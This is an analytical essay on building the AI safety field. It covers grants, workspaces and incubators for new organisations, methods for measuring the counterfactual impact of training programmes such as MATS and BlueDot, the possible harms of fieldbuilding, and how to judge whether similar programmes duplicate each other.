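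The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risk, also makes grants to individuals. In a 2023 comment on Marius Hobbhahn's *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), Linch, one of the fund's managers, said he expected it to prioritise independent researchers and existing grantees over most new organisations, even if it doubled its fundraising. At the time, the fund therefore suited lone researchers better than people starting an institute, but its priorities may have changed since.

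### What a shared workspace adds

A grant pays for a researcher's time, but she may spend that time alone. At a shared workspace such as LISA in London or Constellation in Berkeley, people nearby could tell her that her experiment was badly designed or that someone had already tried it.

LISA houses organisations as well as individuals. According to BlueDot's *Announcing incubator week v2*, in late 2025 BlueDot had an office there alongside Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Workshop Labs. BlueDot brought its incubator participants to LISA for a week and invited founders and funders to meet them. Exona, a start-up from the previous round that works on pricing the risks of AI models, stayed on in BlueDot's co-working space after the week ended. Its founders could ask for introductions in person, which is probably more valuable to a new company than the desk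 space.

Other organisations make much of the decision about who gets into a shared workspace. ARENA chooses its participants and Pivotal chooses its fellows, and both groups work at LISA. Employees get desks because their employers have offices. Constellation runs its own programmes, including Astra, so its selection of fellows also brings newcomers into its community. Independent researchers with a grant but no affiliation may need the company most, but they have no employer or programme to get them in. Funders that pay them to work full-time could usefully help them find a workspace.

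### Help with starting an organisation

Incubators differ mainly in how much a founder must have before applying. Catalyze Impact matches co-founders and gives them mentoring and seed funding. According to *AI safety incubation program applications open*, applicants need a preliminary plan for a research organisation or a willingness to work with someone who has one. Catalyze Impact welcomes experienced researchers, and people who know finance, law or hiring and have a reasonable understanding of AI safety. The organisations it presents include Anchor Research, which tests whether AI systems stay safe when they run for days or weeks, and Wiser Human, whose founders have backgrounds in risk management and software.

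BlueDot Impact's first incubator week brought together seven strangers, and by the first day BlueDot could see that none of them would start something together. It blamed its own selection, since everyone was capable but it had done little to check who might get on. It still backed Exona from that group with £50,000. *Incubator Week* is now for pairs who already know each other. They need knowledge of a relevant field but no idea for an organisation. They spend five days studying a threat, testing possible responses with experts and preparing a pitch. If BlueDot likes the pitch, it can give them up to $200,000 within two weeks.

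BlueDot's approach suits people who already have a friend willing to quit a job and co-found an organisation with them, while Catalyze's suits people who still need a co-founder. BlueDot reports that its 50 past participants have raised over $10 million from other funders. That averages more than $200,000 per participant, but one or two successful start-ups could account for most of the money.

BlueDot separately experimented with a start-up studio, choosing a problem before looking for someone to solve it. It spent three weeks interviewing over 50 experts about stockpiles of protective equipment for pandemics. The idea was that without good respirators, food, water and power workers would stay at home during a severe outbreak, and a lockdown would then collapse. BlueDot knew of fewer than ten people working full-time on such stockpiles, and estimated that one for North America would cost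 $1 billion to $20 billion. It then tried to recruit entrepreneurs who had already built companies.

This is a sensible way to find neglected problems, but few people who have built a company want someone else to choose their next one. BlueDot Impact's November 2026 list of programmes includes Incubator Week but not the studio.

Seldon Lab takes founders who are further along. It runs a 12-week programme in San Francisco for companies that haven't yet raised a seed round, according to *Founder Toolkit*. In Longterm Wiki's *Seldon Lab*, the organisation is reported as claiming that companies it backed have raised over $10 million and sold to major AI companies. Seldon predicts in *Inside Seldon Lab*, an event announcement, that AGI security will become the second-largest industry in history. Founders who plan to sell a product will fit in better than those who want to publish research they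 can't sell.

Halcyon Futures appears to work on a larger scale. According to Granted AI, a grants directory, it has incubated 20 organisations whose members have raised over $350 million within 24 months. That would average over $17.5 million per organisation, though the directory is weak evidence and a few large companies could account for most of the total. Constellation also has an incubator, in addition to the Generator Residency it runs with Kairos.

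| Programme | Whom it takes | What it offers | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyze Impact | People with a research plan, or willing to join someone who has one | Co-founder matching, mentoring, seed funding | At least five organisations, including Anchor Research and Wiser Human |
| BlueDot's Incubator Week | Pairs who know a relevant field; no idea needed | Five days and up to $200,000 in grants | 50 participants; over $10M raised elsewhere |
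| BlueDot's start-up studio | Experienced entrepreneurs | A researched problem and introductions to experts | First project on protective equipment |
| Seldon Lab | Very early companies | Twelve weeks and investment | Over $10M raised by its companies |
| Halcyon Futures | Leaders from business, policy and academia | Grants and investments, sized case by case | 20 organisations; over $350M raised |

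Money raised shows that investors and donors were convinced. It's a reasonable early sign, since an organisation needs money to operate, but a company can raise millions without making AI any safer.

### Whether the field needs more organisations

In September 2023, Marius Hobbhahn argued that there should be more organisations like Apollo Research, though he admitted that having recently started Apollo made him biased. Apollo was hiring, and he thought the applicants it would have to reject could staff a handful of new organisations. He guessed, without a solid method, that the field had between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as places for them. The lower figure was for people who could contribute within a month, and the higher one was for those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring.

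He thought independent research couldn't absorb these people because hardly anyone with a family or an established career would take the risk, and that existing organisations were growing too slowly. He compared the task to the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people, and estimated that 100 to 500 people were working on alignment. He thought the field should grow tenfold every two years if transformative AI might arrive by 2033.

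He also thought little would be lost if an organisation failed, because its staff would otherwise have done no safety work and could look for another job in the field with an extra year of experience. He wanted funders to offer a starter package of perhaps $250,000 to $500,000 to support five people for six months. The team could begin by repeating or extending other people's research, and disband if it didn't work out.

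Ben West replied that anyone able to found an organisation could probably also be a senior manager at an existing one, and might achieve more there. Large organisations tend to add more people than small ones because growth is roughly proportional to size. At 10% a year, a group of 100 adds ten people while a group of five adds one every two years. Hobbhahn answered that a founder could hire faster than existing organisations were then hiring, and that someone with a new research agenda might have nowhere else to pursue it. Another commenter, ShayBenMoshe, pointed out that many people live in countries with no AI safety organisation to join.

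Ajeya Cotra was then the only person at Open Philanthropy working mainly on grants for technical research. She said that new organisations, particularly those with young founders, often brought complications that career grants didn't, so she held them to a higher standard. She also had very little time to assess them. The shortage of grantmakers has persisted.

Three years later, the field has grown much more slowly than Hobbhahn wanted. By McAleese's count it nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, whereas tenfold growth every two years would have multiplied it by about thirty. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that people start somewhere in the low tens of AI safety organisations a year, and that perhaps only a few of these have much impact. If 30 organisations started this year and each hired five people, they would create 150 jobs, far too few for the thousands of people finishing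 research fellowships.

Founders now have more help. A pair who get the full $200,000 from BlueDot have $100,000 each for their first 6 to 12 months, at least as much per person as Hobbhahn's starter package. MATS, a training programme, reports that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 have started an AI safety organisation, and Apollo came out of MATS.

The evidence on West's objection is mixed. BlueDot and Kairos have each quadrupled their staff in about a year, so existing organisations can expand quickly. But both are only a few years old, and neither would have grown if its founders had taken management jobs elsewhere.

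Hobbhahn's argument is weakest in claiming that failure does little harm. That may be true for a junior researcher who had no other offer, but the founder will often be an experienced person who could have supervised several juniors in an existing team. MATS found in interviews with employers that such people are scarce. Hobbhahn anticipated this objection and argued that mentors have to learn by mentoring, which new organisations give them the chance to do. He's right in the long run, but five juniors who start at a new organisation with nobody to supervise them may learn very slowly.

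Employers' difficulty hiring is another reason to doubt that a shortage of jobs is the whole problem. In a single quarter, 79 organisations asked 80,000 Hours for help finding candidates, while thousands of people were applying for fellowships. If the only problem were too few jobs, employers would have little trouble filling them. Many employers want experienced people who need little supervision, and a new organisation would usually be looking for the same people.

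*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid evidence that AI safety has too few founders, and suggests that the shortage might instead be in support for founders. The case for a new organisation is strongest when its founder can supervise people whom nobody else has time for, or works on a problem that existing groups ignore. The engineer probably can't do either yet. She could be a very good second employee for a founder who can, though an organisation that small may not be listed on the job board.

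## Measuring what a programme adds when several share the same people

Suppose the engineer gets a job at a small research organisation. By then she has spoken to an adviser at 80,000 Hours, taken a BlueDot course and spent three months of evenings on a SPAR project. All three organisations can truthfully count her as someone they helped into the field. Together they have added at most one engineer to the field, and possibly none, since she might have found the job without them.

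### Reach, placements and counterfactual effect

Reach is the number of people who come into contact with a programme. A placement is a participant's later move into a full-time AI safety role. The counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. Funders pay for the counterfactual effect, but reach is much easier to measure.

Visitors to the 80,000 Hours job board clicked on vacancies about 960,000 times in 2024. The organisation knows of 142 people who found a position through the board that year, although it thinks the true number could be up to three times as high. Its headhunters ran 491 searches between 2023 and mid-2025, and it had learned of 24 placements on which those searches had some counterfactual effect.

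Even those 24 placements may have added fewer than 24 people to the field. A candidate may have moved from one safety organisation to another, or taken a job that someone nearly as good would otherwise have got. 80,000 Hours argues in its guide to fieldbuilding that the best candidate for a role is often much better than the second-best. If so, finding that person helps the employer a lot even if the field doesn't grow.

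### 80,000 Hours' estimate for BlueDot

In the same guide, 80,000 Hours estimates how many careers BlueDot is responsible for. BlueDot had by then reached over 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom had full-time AI safety roles. 80,000 Hours assumes the courses made each person in those roles around 10% more likely to join the field, which it treats as equivalent to nearly 100 careers (1,000 × 0.10). In a footnote, it says this leaves out alumni who will take jobs later, alumni who will eventually leave, and the work of facilitators who aren't on BlueDot's staff, but it considers 100 a reasonable approximation.

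Nobody measured the 10%. 80,000 Hours offers it as a cautious guess, and the answer moves in direct proportion to it.

| Share of the 1,000 who joined because of BlueDot | Careers added |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10 |
| 5% | 50 |
| 10% | 100 |
| 20% | 200 |
| 50% | 500 |

It also matters what the 10% is a percentage of. If the course makes someone 10% more likely to join, for example by raising her chance from 50% to 55%, BlueDot would deserve credit for about 91 of the 1,000 careers. If it instead adds ten percentage points to the chance of everyone who takes it, including the 6,000 who have no such job, BlueDot would deserve credit for 700 careers.

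The figure of 1,000 alumni is also doubtful, since it would be between a third and nearly all of the field, depending on how large the field is thought to be. If only 500 alumni have roles that a funder worried about extinction would count, the estimate halves.

80,000 Hours uses the estimate to argue that BlueDot's staff, then seven people, each contributed more than they would have in direct work. This could hold even if the figure were much lower than 10%. The seven staff gave up seven careers in direct work, so BlueDot needed to make the difference for more than seven of the 1,000 people, or 0.7%. That assumes the staff would have been no better at direct work than the people they taught, and it leaves out the facilitators' time and the donors' money. Counting those as well, BlueDot would look like a poor use of money at 1% but a very good one at 10%.

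### What BlueDot found when it looked up its alumni

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* follows the 342 people BlueDot offered places that year. BlueDot judged from their applications that 18 were already working on AI safety. It later searched for all 342 online and surveyed them in January 2024, and concluded that 123 were now working on AI safety roughly full-time, an increase of 105.

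BlueDot then compared what those 105 people were doing with the plans in their applications. Eighty-five had already wanted to work in AI safety, and the other 20 had expressed no interest in it. BlueDot believes that most of the 20 wouldn't be in the field without the course, although it counts all 20 in its conclusion.

BlueDot made the difference for 16% of the 123 if it did so for all 20, and for 9% if it did so for only 11, a bare majority. 80,000 Hours' guess of 10% is within this range from BlueDot's own results. At BlueDot's figure of £440 a student, the whole course cost about £150,000, or between £7,500 and £13,700 for each person it brought into the field. That is much less than the $40,800 that MATS said one more fellow would cost.

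The figure of 20 may be too high, because ChatGPT came out during the period and some of these people might have become interested in AI safety just by using it and reading the news. BlueDot also judged its own success, and in 2022 it didn't know who was attending its sessions, so someone who accepted a place, never turned up and later found a job would have counted as a graduate.

It could also be too low. Applicants had good reason to claim an interest in AI safety because the form decided whether they got in, so some of the 85 probably had no serious plan to work in the field. Others had one but would have given up without the programme. BlueDot says it also helped the 85 find useful roles sooner. If each of them started six months earlier, they would have contributed about 42 extra years of work between them, compared with 100 years from the 20 newcomers if each stays for five. An evaluator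 who counts only the newcomers would miss a good part of the benefit.

BlueDot now runs its courses quite differently, tracking attendance and disbanding groups that too few people attend. More than a third of the 2022 group were working in the field by 2024, compared with about one in seven of the 7,000 people in the 80,000 Hours estimate. Many of the later participants have had less time to find jobs, but they may also have been less committed from the start, in which case the 16% wouldn't apply to them.

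### Why a high placement rate can mean little

MATS reports that 80% of its alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. Including the 2025 fellows lowers the share to 75%, presumably because they have had less time to find work.

*MATS alumni impact analysis* found a similar result in 2024. Of the 72 alumni who answered its survey, a response rate of 46%, 78% were working on AI alignment, with 49% in a job or internship and 29% doing independent research. The share among everyone surveyed would be 36% if none of the people who didn't reply were working on alignment, and 90% if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but alumni with a good job to report were probably more willing to reply.

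MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. The analysis of that survey warns that respondents were mostly engaged and successful alumni, and treats their answers as an upper bound on what MATS achieved. It also says that alumni's views of how MATS helped them aren't a controlled estimate. Looking everyone up online, as BlueDot did, reduces the problem of missing replies, though it can overlook people who don't advertise their work.

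Applying the 80% to every fellowship would be a mistake. Chris Clay looked up more than 600 current participants and alumni of nine fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, and his data also suggest a figure of around 80%. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that he gave several reasons for doubting it. *Talent Constraints* predicts lower rates for short and remote programmes, and for programmes whose fellows are less committed to the mission, though it adds that programmes with less committed fellows have more room to change what people do.

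Ranking programmes by placement rate can favour those that add less. One fellowship might take people who already have a 75% chance of joining the field and raise that to 80%, adding five careers for every hundred fellows. Another might take people with a 10% chance and raise it to 30%, adding twenty. A funder who compared their placement rates would choose the first. The managers of the second would also have an incentive to admit people who would probably join the field anyway, because doing so would raise their placement rate.

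Careers are a crude unit of measurement. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", but he counts as one placement, the same as a junior researcher who leaves after a year. Careers may also become less valuable if AI systems take over more of the research. One commenter on Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) expected that perhaps half the people who start in the next year will always be worse at research than the best AI systems. Bergal, who works on fieldbuilding grants at Coefficient Giving, replied to a related question about short timelines that many people do useful work within a year of first getting involved.

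### What Coefficient Giving's survey can support

Bergal's post describes the survey that 80,000 Hours relies on to claim that fieldbuilding works. In 2023 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, surveyed 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to do so. They included staff at AI companies and research organisations as well as people early in their careers. In one question, Coefficient Giving asked respondents to name the four most important influences on their career, without suggesting any.

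Sixty percent of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. University groups came first, with 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20% and the effective altruism conferences with 12%. The writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for over two decades, was named by 11%. Only six people named MATS, and five named the online course that became part of BlueDot.

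The survey mostly captured what influenced people between 2020 and 2022, when MATS and BlueDot were new and small, so their low numbers don't show that they are ineffective. The survey is evidence for student groups and 80,000 Hours as they were then, but it provides very little evidence about the programmes that now receive much of the money. It also appears to be the survey that Chin and Rodskog cite in favour of university groups, in which case the two citations are a single piece of evidence.

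Besides the problems of self-reporting to a funder, Bergal mentions that her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through fieldbuilding organisations. An influence can also be important without being decisive. Someone could sincerely list her student group among her top four influences even if she would have ended up in the same job without it.

In 2022 Claire Zabel, who then led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in this area, explained that her team was spending less time evaluating proposals, partly because of this kind of evidence. Enough people doing promising work had said that its grantees helped them, often without being asked about specific projects, and more evaluation seemed unlikely to change its decisions. She preferred to spend the time creating new programmes. This approach was sensible for deciding whether to fund a programme at all. It helps much less when a funder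 such as Bergal's team, which gave away over $150 million in 2025, has to choose between two programmes that are both clearly worth something.

Zabel also worried about measurability bias, a tendency to favour projects with impressive numbers. She feared that her team would fund projects with large audiences and famous names rather than careful work with a few exceptionally promising people. Asking programmes for better data could make this bias worse if they report whatever is easiest to count.

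### Comparing participants with rejected applicants

The next step is to find out what happened to similar people who didn't take part. For *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an evaluation specialist with no stake in any of the programmes audited 17 of them, including MATS, SPAR, ARENA, BlueDot, Astra and Horizon. None of the 17 publishes a comparison group or any follow-up of rejected applicants.

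MATS could fairly easily estimate what it adds by checking, a year after its summer 2026 programme, what had become of the 126 people who received offers and the 63 on the waiting list. If 80% of the fellows and 60% of those who stayed on the waiting list were working in the field, MATS could claim to have raised people's chances of doing so by up to 20 percentage points. The true effect would probably be smaller because mentors had preferred the fellows. With groups of this size, chance could easily produce a gap of 10 points but would be unlikely to produce one of 20.

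Many people on the waiting list would go to Astra or another fellowship instead, so the comparison would show how much better MATS is than the next-best programme. Funders need this comparison if the other programmes will continue anyway, but it wouldn't show what fellowships as a whole achieve. Some rejected applicants would also become MATS fellows later, since 26% of that summer's applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*.

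Rejection can also discourage people. A commenter on Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which evaluates another research programme, thought rejection mostly hurts applicants who are very uncertain and feel they need permission to do this work. If some applicants give up because MATS rejects them, the gap between fellows and rejected applicants widens, and using that gap to measure MATS's impact would count the harm from rejection as a benefit of the programme.

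The same commenter recalled that AI Safety Camp had admitted about 80% of applicants in 2018, while MATS admitted around 3% in 2023, and didn't think the two programmes should be compared directly. An evaluator can instead compare each programme's participants with its own rejected applicants, then compare the size of the two gaps.

A lottery would be better still. MATS could give the last 20 places at random to 40 applicants whom mentors can't rank, and follow all 40. Over several rounds, this would give a fair comparison between those who got a place and those who didn't. It would lower the quality of the cohort very little, since applications predict mentors' later ratings poorly. Some applicants would dislike losing a place by chance, but many already lose one for reasons that are close to random.

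### Dividing the credit for one career

Even with a perfect comparison for each programme, a funder couldn't simply add the results together. In an invented example, 100 similar people might take a course, a fellowship, both or neither.

| Programmes taken | Chance of entering the field | People who enter, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 10 |
| Course only | 0.2 | 20 |
| Fellowship only | 0.4 | 40 |
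| Both | 0.7 | 70 |

If all 100 people take both the course and the fellowship, 70 enter the field instead of 10, a gain of 0.6 per person. Without the course, only 40 would have entered, so its organisers claim a gain of 0.3. Without the fellowship, only 20 would have entered, so its organisers claim 0.5. Each claim is correct, but a funder who added them would get 0.8 and credit the two programmes with 80 extra careers when they had produced 60. If each programme had instead reported all 70 people as placements, the total would have been 140.

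The claims add up to more than the combined effect because the programmes help each other. Alone, the course adds 0.1 and the fellowship 0.3. Taking both adds another 0.2, perhaps because people learn enough on the course to do well in the fellowship, and each programme counts all of that 0.2 as its own.

The Shapley value is one way to divide such a gain among the programmes. Each programme's share is the amount it would add to those already running, averaged over every order in which the programmes could have started one at a time.

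| Order | Course adds | Fellowship adds |
|---|---|---|
| Course first, then fellowship | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Fellowship first, then course | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average (Shapley share) | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The Shapley shares add up to 0.6, so nobody counts the same career twice. They are useful for an annual report covering a funder's whole portfolio, but can mislead someone deciding which programme to close. If the fellowship will carry on regardless, closing the course loses 0.3 per person, and a funder who used the course's share of 0.2 would undervalue it by a third.

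Adding up counterfactual claims can also understate what the programmes add together. Suppose taking both programmes gave a chance of only 0.45. The course would add 0.05 for someone who does the fellowship, and the fellowship would add 0.25 for someone who does the course. These claims add up to 0.30, but closing both programmes would lower the chance by 0.35.

Nobody has the data to calculate Shapley shares. With two programmes, an evaluator needs to know a person's chance of entering the field under each of four combinations of programmes, and with ten programmes there are 1,024 combinations. But the overlap is certainly large. 80,000 Hours counts nearly 1,000 BlueDot alumni in the field and says it has supported over 1,000 people itself. MATS had trained 446 fellows by early 2026, and if 80% of them work in the field, that is about 360 more. These counts add up to over 2,300, before adding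 SPAR, GovAI or any student group, in a field of somewhere between 1,100 and 3,000 people. Clay found that over 10% of the fellows in his data went on to do a second fellowship, so even programmes at the same stage share some alumni.

Adam Kaufman's account of his career, included in Bergal's post, shows why credit is hard to divide. He works at Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. He thinks that Harvard's AI safety student group made a real difference, that a conversation with Redwood's chief executive probably got him the job, and that he needed the internship he did there through MATS. If all three were necessary, the counterfactual test gives each of them full credit, so adding up the credit counts his career three times. The Shapley method gives each a third of the credit, so his career is counted once.

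Programmes could start by asking alumni what else they had taken part in and reporting results separately for those who had done nothing else. Funders could also stop adding up the results claimed by organisations that share participants.

### Whether a job at an AI company counts as success

All these calculations depend on what counts as a good outcome. Bergal's examples of people doing high-impact work include Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind and Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI. Someone who thinks, as Geoffrey Miller does, that safety staff mainly help AI companies to race ahead would count both as bad outcomes.

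Job titles don't reliably show whether someone works on AI capabilities, meaning making AI more powerful. In *MATS alumni impact analysis*, three alumni said they were working on capabilities. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which builds the models that later training refines. Another described the work as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". The third was working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety, which most people wouldn't call capabilities work.

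Three respondents to that 2024 survey chose the capabilities category, but two answered too late for the statistics, so the reported share was only 1.4%. Someone from MATS has since commented on Bergal's post that, according to its career records, alumni in safety roles outnumber those in capabilities roles eight to one. That would put about 11% of alumni in either kind of role in capabilities. The two figures come from different years and methods, so the share may not have grown, but the later figure is the safer guide because the 1.4% was a single person.

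The same commenter doesn't find this alarming and thinks one extra safety researcher might offset about 100 extra capabilities researchers. Another commenter, borrowing an argument from Ryan Kidd, argued that MATS could do good even if half its fellows went to work on capabilities. In their invented example, MATS adds 500 people to each side of a field with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, which improves the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1.

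This is right if the ratio is what matters. It is much less reassuring if the main danger is that AI arrives too soon, because 500 more people would be speeding it up. A third commenter thought safety research itself could add to the danger if it makes today's systems more useful without helping to control much smarter ones.

When a MATS fellow joins a company's pretraining team, the harm is smaller than it looks, because the company would otherwise have hired someone else. The benefit of a fellow joining its safety team is smaller for the same reason. An evaluator who discounts the harm has to discount the benefit too, but some supporters of fieldbuilding discount only the harm.

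A programme could report its results properly without resolving this dispute by giving separate figures for safety work outside the companies, safety work inside them and capabilities work. Donors who disagree could then each calculate their own total, which they can't do from a single figure of 80%.

### How fieldbuilding can do harm

The most serious charge against fieldbuilding, made by a commenter on Bergal's post, is that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, loosely speaking, founded as a result of earlier efforts to get people to worry about existential risk. If those companies count among fieldbuilding's results, it has probably done far more harm than good so far.

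Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that anyone who counts the costs this broadly must count the benefits just as broadly. These include a community that has a long public record of taking the problem seriously and that people can now turn to for ideas. He still found it quite plausible that the net effect is negative. Bergal is more optimistic. She doubts that the companies' founders sped up AI enough to matter much, and thinks that without the movement the world would face the same risks with less understanding and less time to prepare. She also argues that so much money now goes into AI that today's programmes can hardly speed it up further.

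Her argument is stronger about the present than about the past. A course that sends three more engineers to an AI company in 2026 makes almost no difference to how fast the industry moves. It is much harder to say when different founders would have started the leading companies, or whether they would have cared about safety.

Habryka thinks some fieldbuilding is predictably very good and some predictably very bad, and he roughly judges a programme by where its participants end up. He is wary of programmes that mostly send people into jobs that reward building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, and he favours those that put people in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. By this test, a strong record of placing people at AI companies would count against a programme.

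Other harms are smaller and more common. 80,000 Hours lists several, including steering people into less useful work than they would otherwise have done, and bringing in people who do the job badly or alienate potential allies. It also reports the view that the field has made political agreement harder by linking AI safety with liberal politics. Bergal adds the risk of empowering people who go on to damage the field, and mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX.

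80,000 Hours thinks bad outcomes are much rarer than good ones. It says that fieldbuilders mostly prompt people to think harder about their careers, that people tend to notice when advice doesn't suit them, and that few give up on AI safety after one bad impression. The last claim is the hardest to check, because people who were put off rarely answer surveys.

Most evaluations also leave out what participants would otherwise have done. One commenter described meeting dozens of people with experience in public health and other worthy work who seemed to feel pressure to move into AI regardless of their skills. Another replied that two doctors with strong public health backgrounds are now doing exceptional work on AI risk, and that capable people often hold back because they underestimate themselves. Both can be right, but if a nurse who ran a good vaccination programme becomes a mediocre policy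 researcher, the fellowship that trained her records a placement and no one records the loss to her clinic.

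## Judging whether two programmes duplicate each other

The engineer could apply to MATS, Astra, Pivotal and SPAR in the same year, and all four would offer her a research project and a mentor. Programmes this similar can still serve different people, and two that serve the same people may both be worth having. A second programme duplicates the first only when it adds less than the same money and staff would add on another task.

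### Five questions to ask about each programme

- Whom does it admit? Past participants are better evidence than the advertisement, because most programmes say they welcome a wide range of people.
- At what stage do they join? Someone who has just heard of AI safety needs different help from someone with two published papers.
- What do they leave with? It could be basic knowledge, a finished project, a reference, a grant or a job.
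- Where and when does it run? A part-time online programme and a full-time one in Berkeley can teach the same things to people who could never swap places.
- Which scarce input does it use? It might be mentors, strong applicants, experienced staff or money.

The answers about admission, stage, results and timing show whether the same person could use either programme. While the engineer needs to keep her job, SPAR and MATS aren't interchangeable for her, even if the same mentor would supervise the same project at both.

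When the same person could use either programme, the degree of duplication depends mostly on whether the programmes draw on the same scarce input, such as mentors. Suppose a new fellowship has 40 mentors with one fellow each, but 25 of them would otherwise have taken a fellow at an existing programme that can't replace them. The field then gains only 15 places. At Kidd's figure of $40,800 a fellow, the new fellowship costs about $1.6 million, or nearly $109,000 for each place it adds. A funder should compare that sum with other uses of the money, such as paying experienced researchers to spend more time mentoring.

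Two programmes can look like duplicates when compared only on admission and stage. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (updated September 2026) sorts programmes into a grid by readiness and track (technical research, policy and generalist work), and puts SPAR, AI Safety Camp and ERA in the same cell. One commenter liked the grid but called that grouping "wild", because some of these programmes are part-time and unpaid while others are full-time, paid and competitive. Asking where and when each one runs would have separated them.

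The test is easiest to apply before a programme exists. Erwan suggests that a fieldbuilder in his MATS stream might design workshops to teach policymakers about AI risks. GovAI already planned to teach staff from Congress and the executive branch, so the fieldbuilder should first find out who GovAI can't take and whether both programmes would need the same few speakers.

### Three pairs that look alike

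| | 80,000 Hours and BlueDot | MATS and Astra | AISafety.com's jobs page and the 80,000 Hours job board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom they admit | Anyone for articles and readings; selected people for calls and courses | People ready for full-time work with a mentor, perhaps by different criteria | Anyone |
| Stage | First contact through to a job | Usually just before a first job in the field | Looking for a job |
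| What people leave with | Advice and introductions from both; a course and sometimes a grant from BlueDot | A project and a mentor's reference | A list of vacancies |
| Where and when | Mostly online; BlueDot also runs programmes in person | MATS: 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London. Astra: six months in the Bay Area | Online at any time |
| Scarce input | Advisers and strong candidates | Mentors and strong applicants | Staff time for finding and checking vacancies |

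80,000 Hours began with written advice and individual calls, and BlueDot with discussion groups, but their work has since become more similar. 80,000 Hours' *Our strategy* describes its work as explaining why and how to make advanced AI go well, and helping people get into roles where they can do that, which could also describe BlueDot's work.

BlueDot's job advertisements show how far it has moved into placement. A 2025 advertisement, copied in PCDN's *Senior AI Governance Specialist*, sought someone to spend 30% of the job connecting graduates with roles and another 30% designing courses. A 2026 listing on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* is for a technical specialist who would also advise people and review grants. BlueDot Impact's staff list includes a separate "Talent Investing" team. Meanwhile, 80,000 Hours has narrowed its focus to roughly the subject BlueDot teaches.

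Their advice still differs. BlueDot tells newcomers to start from a problem rather than from open jobs, while 80,000 Hours runs the best-known job list. 80,000 Hours can offer a call to only about one applicant in seven, so having a second adviser does little harm. Overlap in placement is harder to justify, because a hiring manager gains little from getting the same name from a third organisation. BlueDot and 80,000 Hours both want to put the same experienced people in touch with the same employers, and Constellation also has a team for matching people to opportunities, according to Constellation's *Talent Mobilization Program Coordinator*.

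80,000 Hours avoids some duplication between its advising, headhunting and job board by running them as one organisation. It says its programmes "collaborate much more closely than separate organisations would", with fortnightly meetings of senior staff and someone from another team on every hiring committee. BlueDot and 80,000 Hours could agree which of them contacts a candidate first without working together that closely.

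MATS and Astra are closer to substitutes. A researcher who can move to the Bay Area could do either and then apply for the same jobs. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Żurek says they "might have different admission criteria", so an excellent applicant for one could be a poor match for the other. This is plausible, but she doesn't compare the people each programme accepts. The difference in length is better established, and six months suits someone who wants to try a harder project.

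Whether running both MATS and Astra is wasteful depends mainly on whether Astra's mentors would otherwise have supervised at MATS, which a funder could check by asking them. Researchers who applied to mentor at MATS in the winter of 2024–25 asked for nearly three times as many fellows as it had places, so there was probably room for another programme, although MATS's advisers had scored some of those researchers too low to accept. Strong applicants weren't scarce either, at least in summer 2026, when MATS had 63 people on its waiting list whom mentors had ranked. Astra could have accepted all 63 without taking any fellows from MATS.

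AISafety.com's jobs page reuses part of the 80,000 Hours database, as Robertson and colleagues explain, so it duplicates little work but has the same omissions. If 80,000 Hours misses a job at a new organisation in Nairobi, an engineer who checks both sites won't find it. A separately compiled list would take more work but might include it.

### When a second programme gives people a second chance

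As with job listings, a second programme's selection process helps only if its decisions can differ from the first's. Suppose a strong applicant has a 30% chance of an offer from each of two programmes. If they judge her independently, the chance that both reject her is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so she has a 51% chance of at least one offer. If they always reach the same decision, her chance stays at 30%.

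Real programmes probably fall in between. The table keeps her chance of getting into the first programme at 30% and varies her chance of getting into the second after the first rejects her.

| Chance at the second programme after a rejection by the first | Chance of at least one offer |
|---|---|
| 30% (independent judgements) | 51% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 10% | 37% |
| 0% (judgements coincide) | 30% |

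All this assumes that the second programme adds places. Suppose two programmes with 30 places each draw the same 100 equally strong applicants. If the programmes choose independently, about 51 people get an offer and nine of them get two, which leaves nine places for people on the waiting lists. If both choose the same 30 people, 30 places stay empty unless the programmes have good waiting lists and time to use them.

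Now suppose a programme with 30 places splits into two with 15 places each, dividing its mentors between them. Each applicant has a 15% chance at either and about a 28% chance of at least one offer. Applicants now fill in two forms for slightly worse odds than before, and the field still has only 30 places.

There is some evidence that selectors' judgements differ. SPAR tells rejected applicants that mentors often have more strong applicants than places and that each mentor decides differently. Pivotal has found that a strong match with a particular mentor can often matter more than an applicant's overall background. Selectors also make mistakes. In *Lateral workshop applications*, Jacob admits that he and his fellow reviewers surely rejected a handful of people because the reviewers misread how they had presented their experience.

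Programmes often judge much the same material. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) advises applicants to polish their general answers for MATS, because most fellowships ask similar questions and applicants can mostly copy the answers. Copying saves time, but an unconvincing answer will hurt the applicant everywhere she sends it. Programmes' judgements could coincide even more if several of them used the same language model to grade against similar criteria. But Żurek reports that most people running these programmes are very sceptical of letting AI review CVs, except sometimes to reject obvious mismatches.

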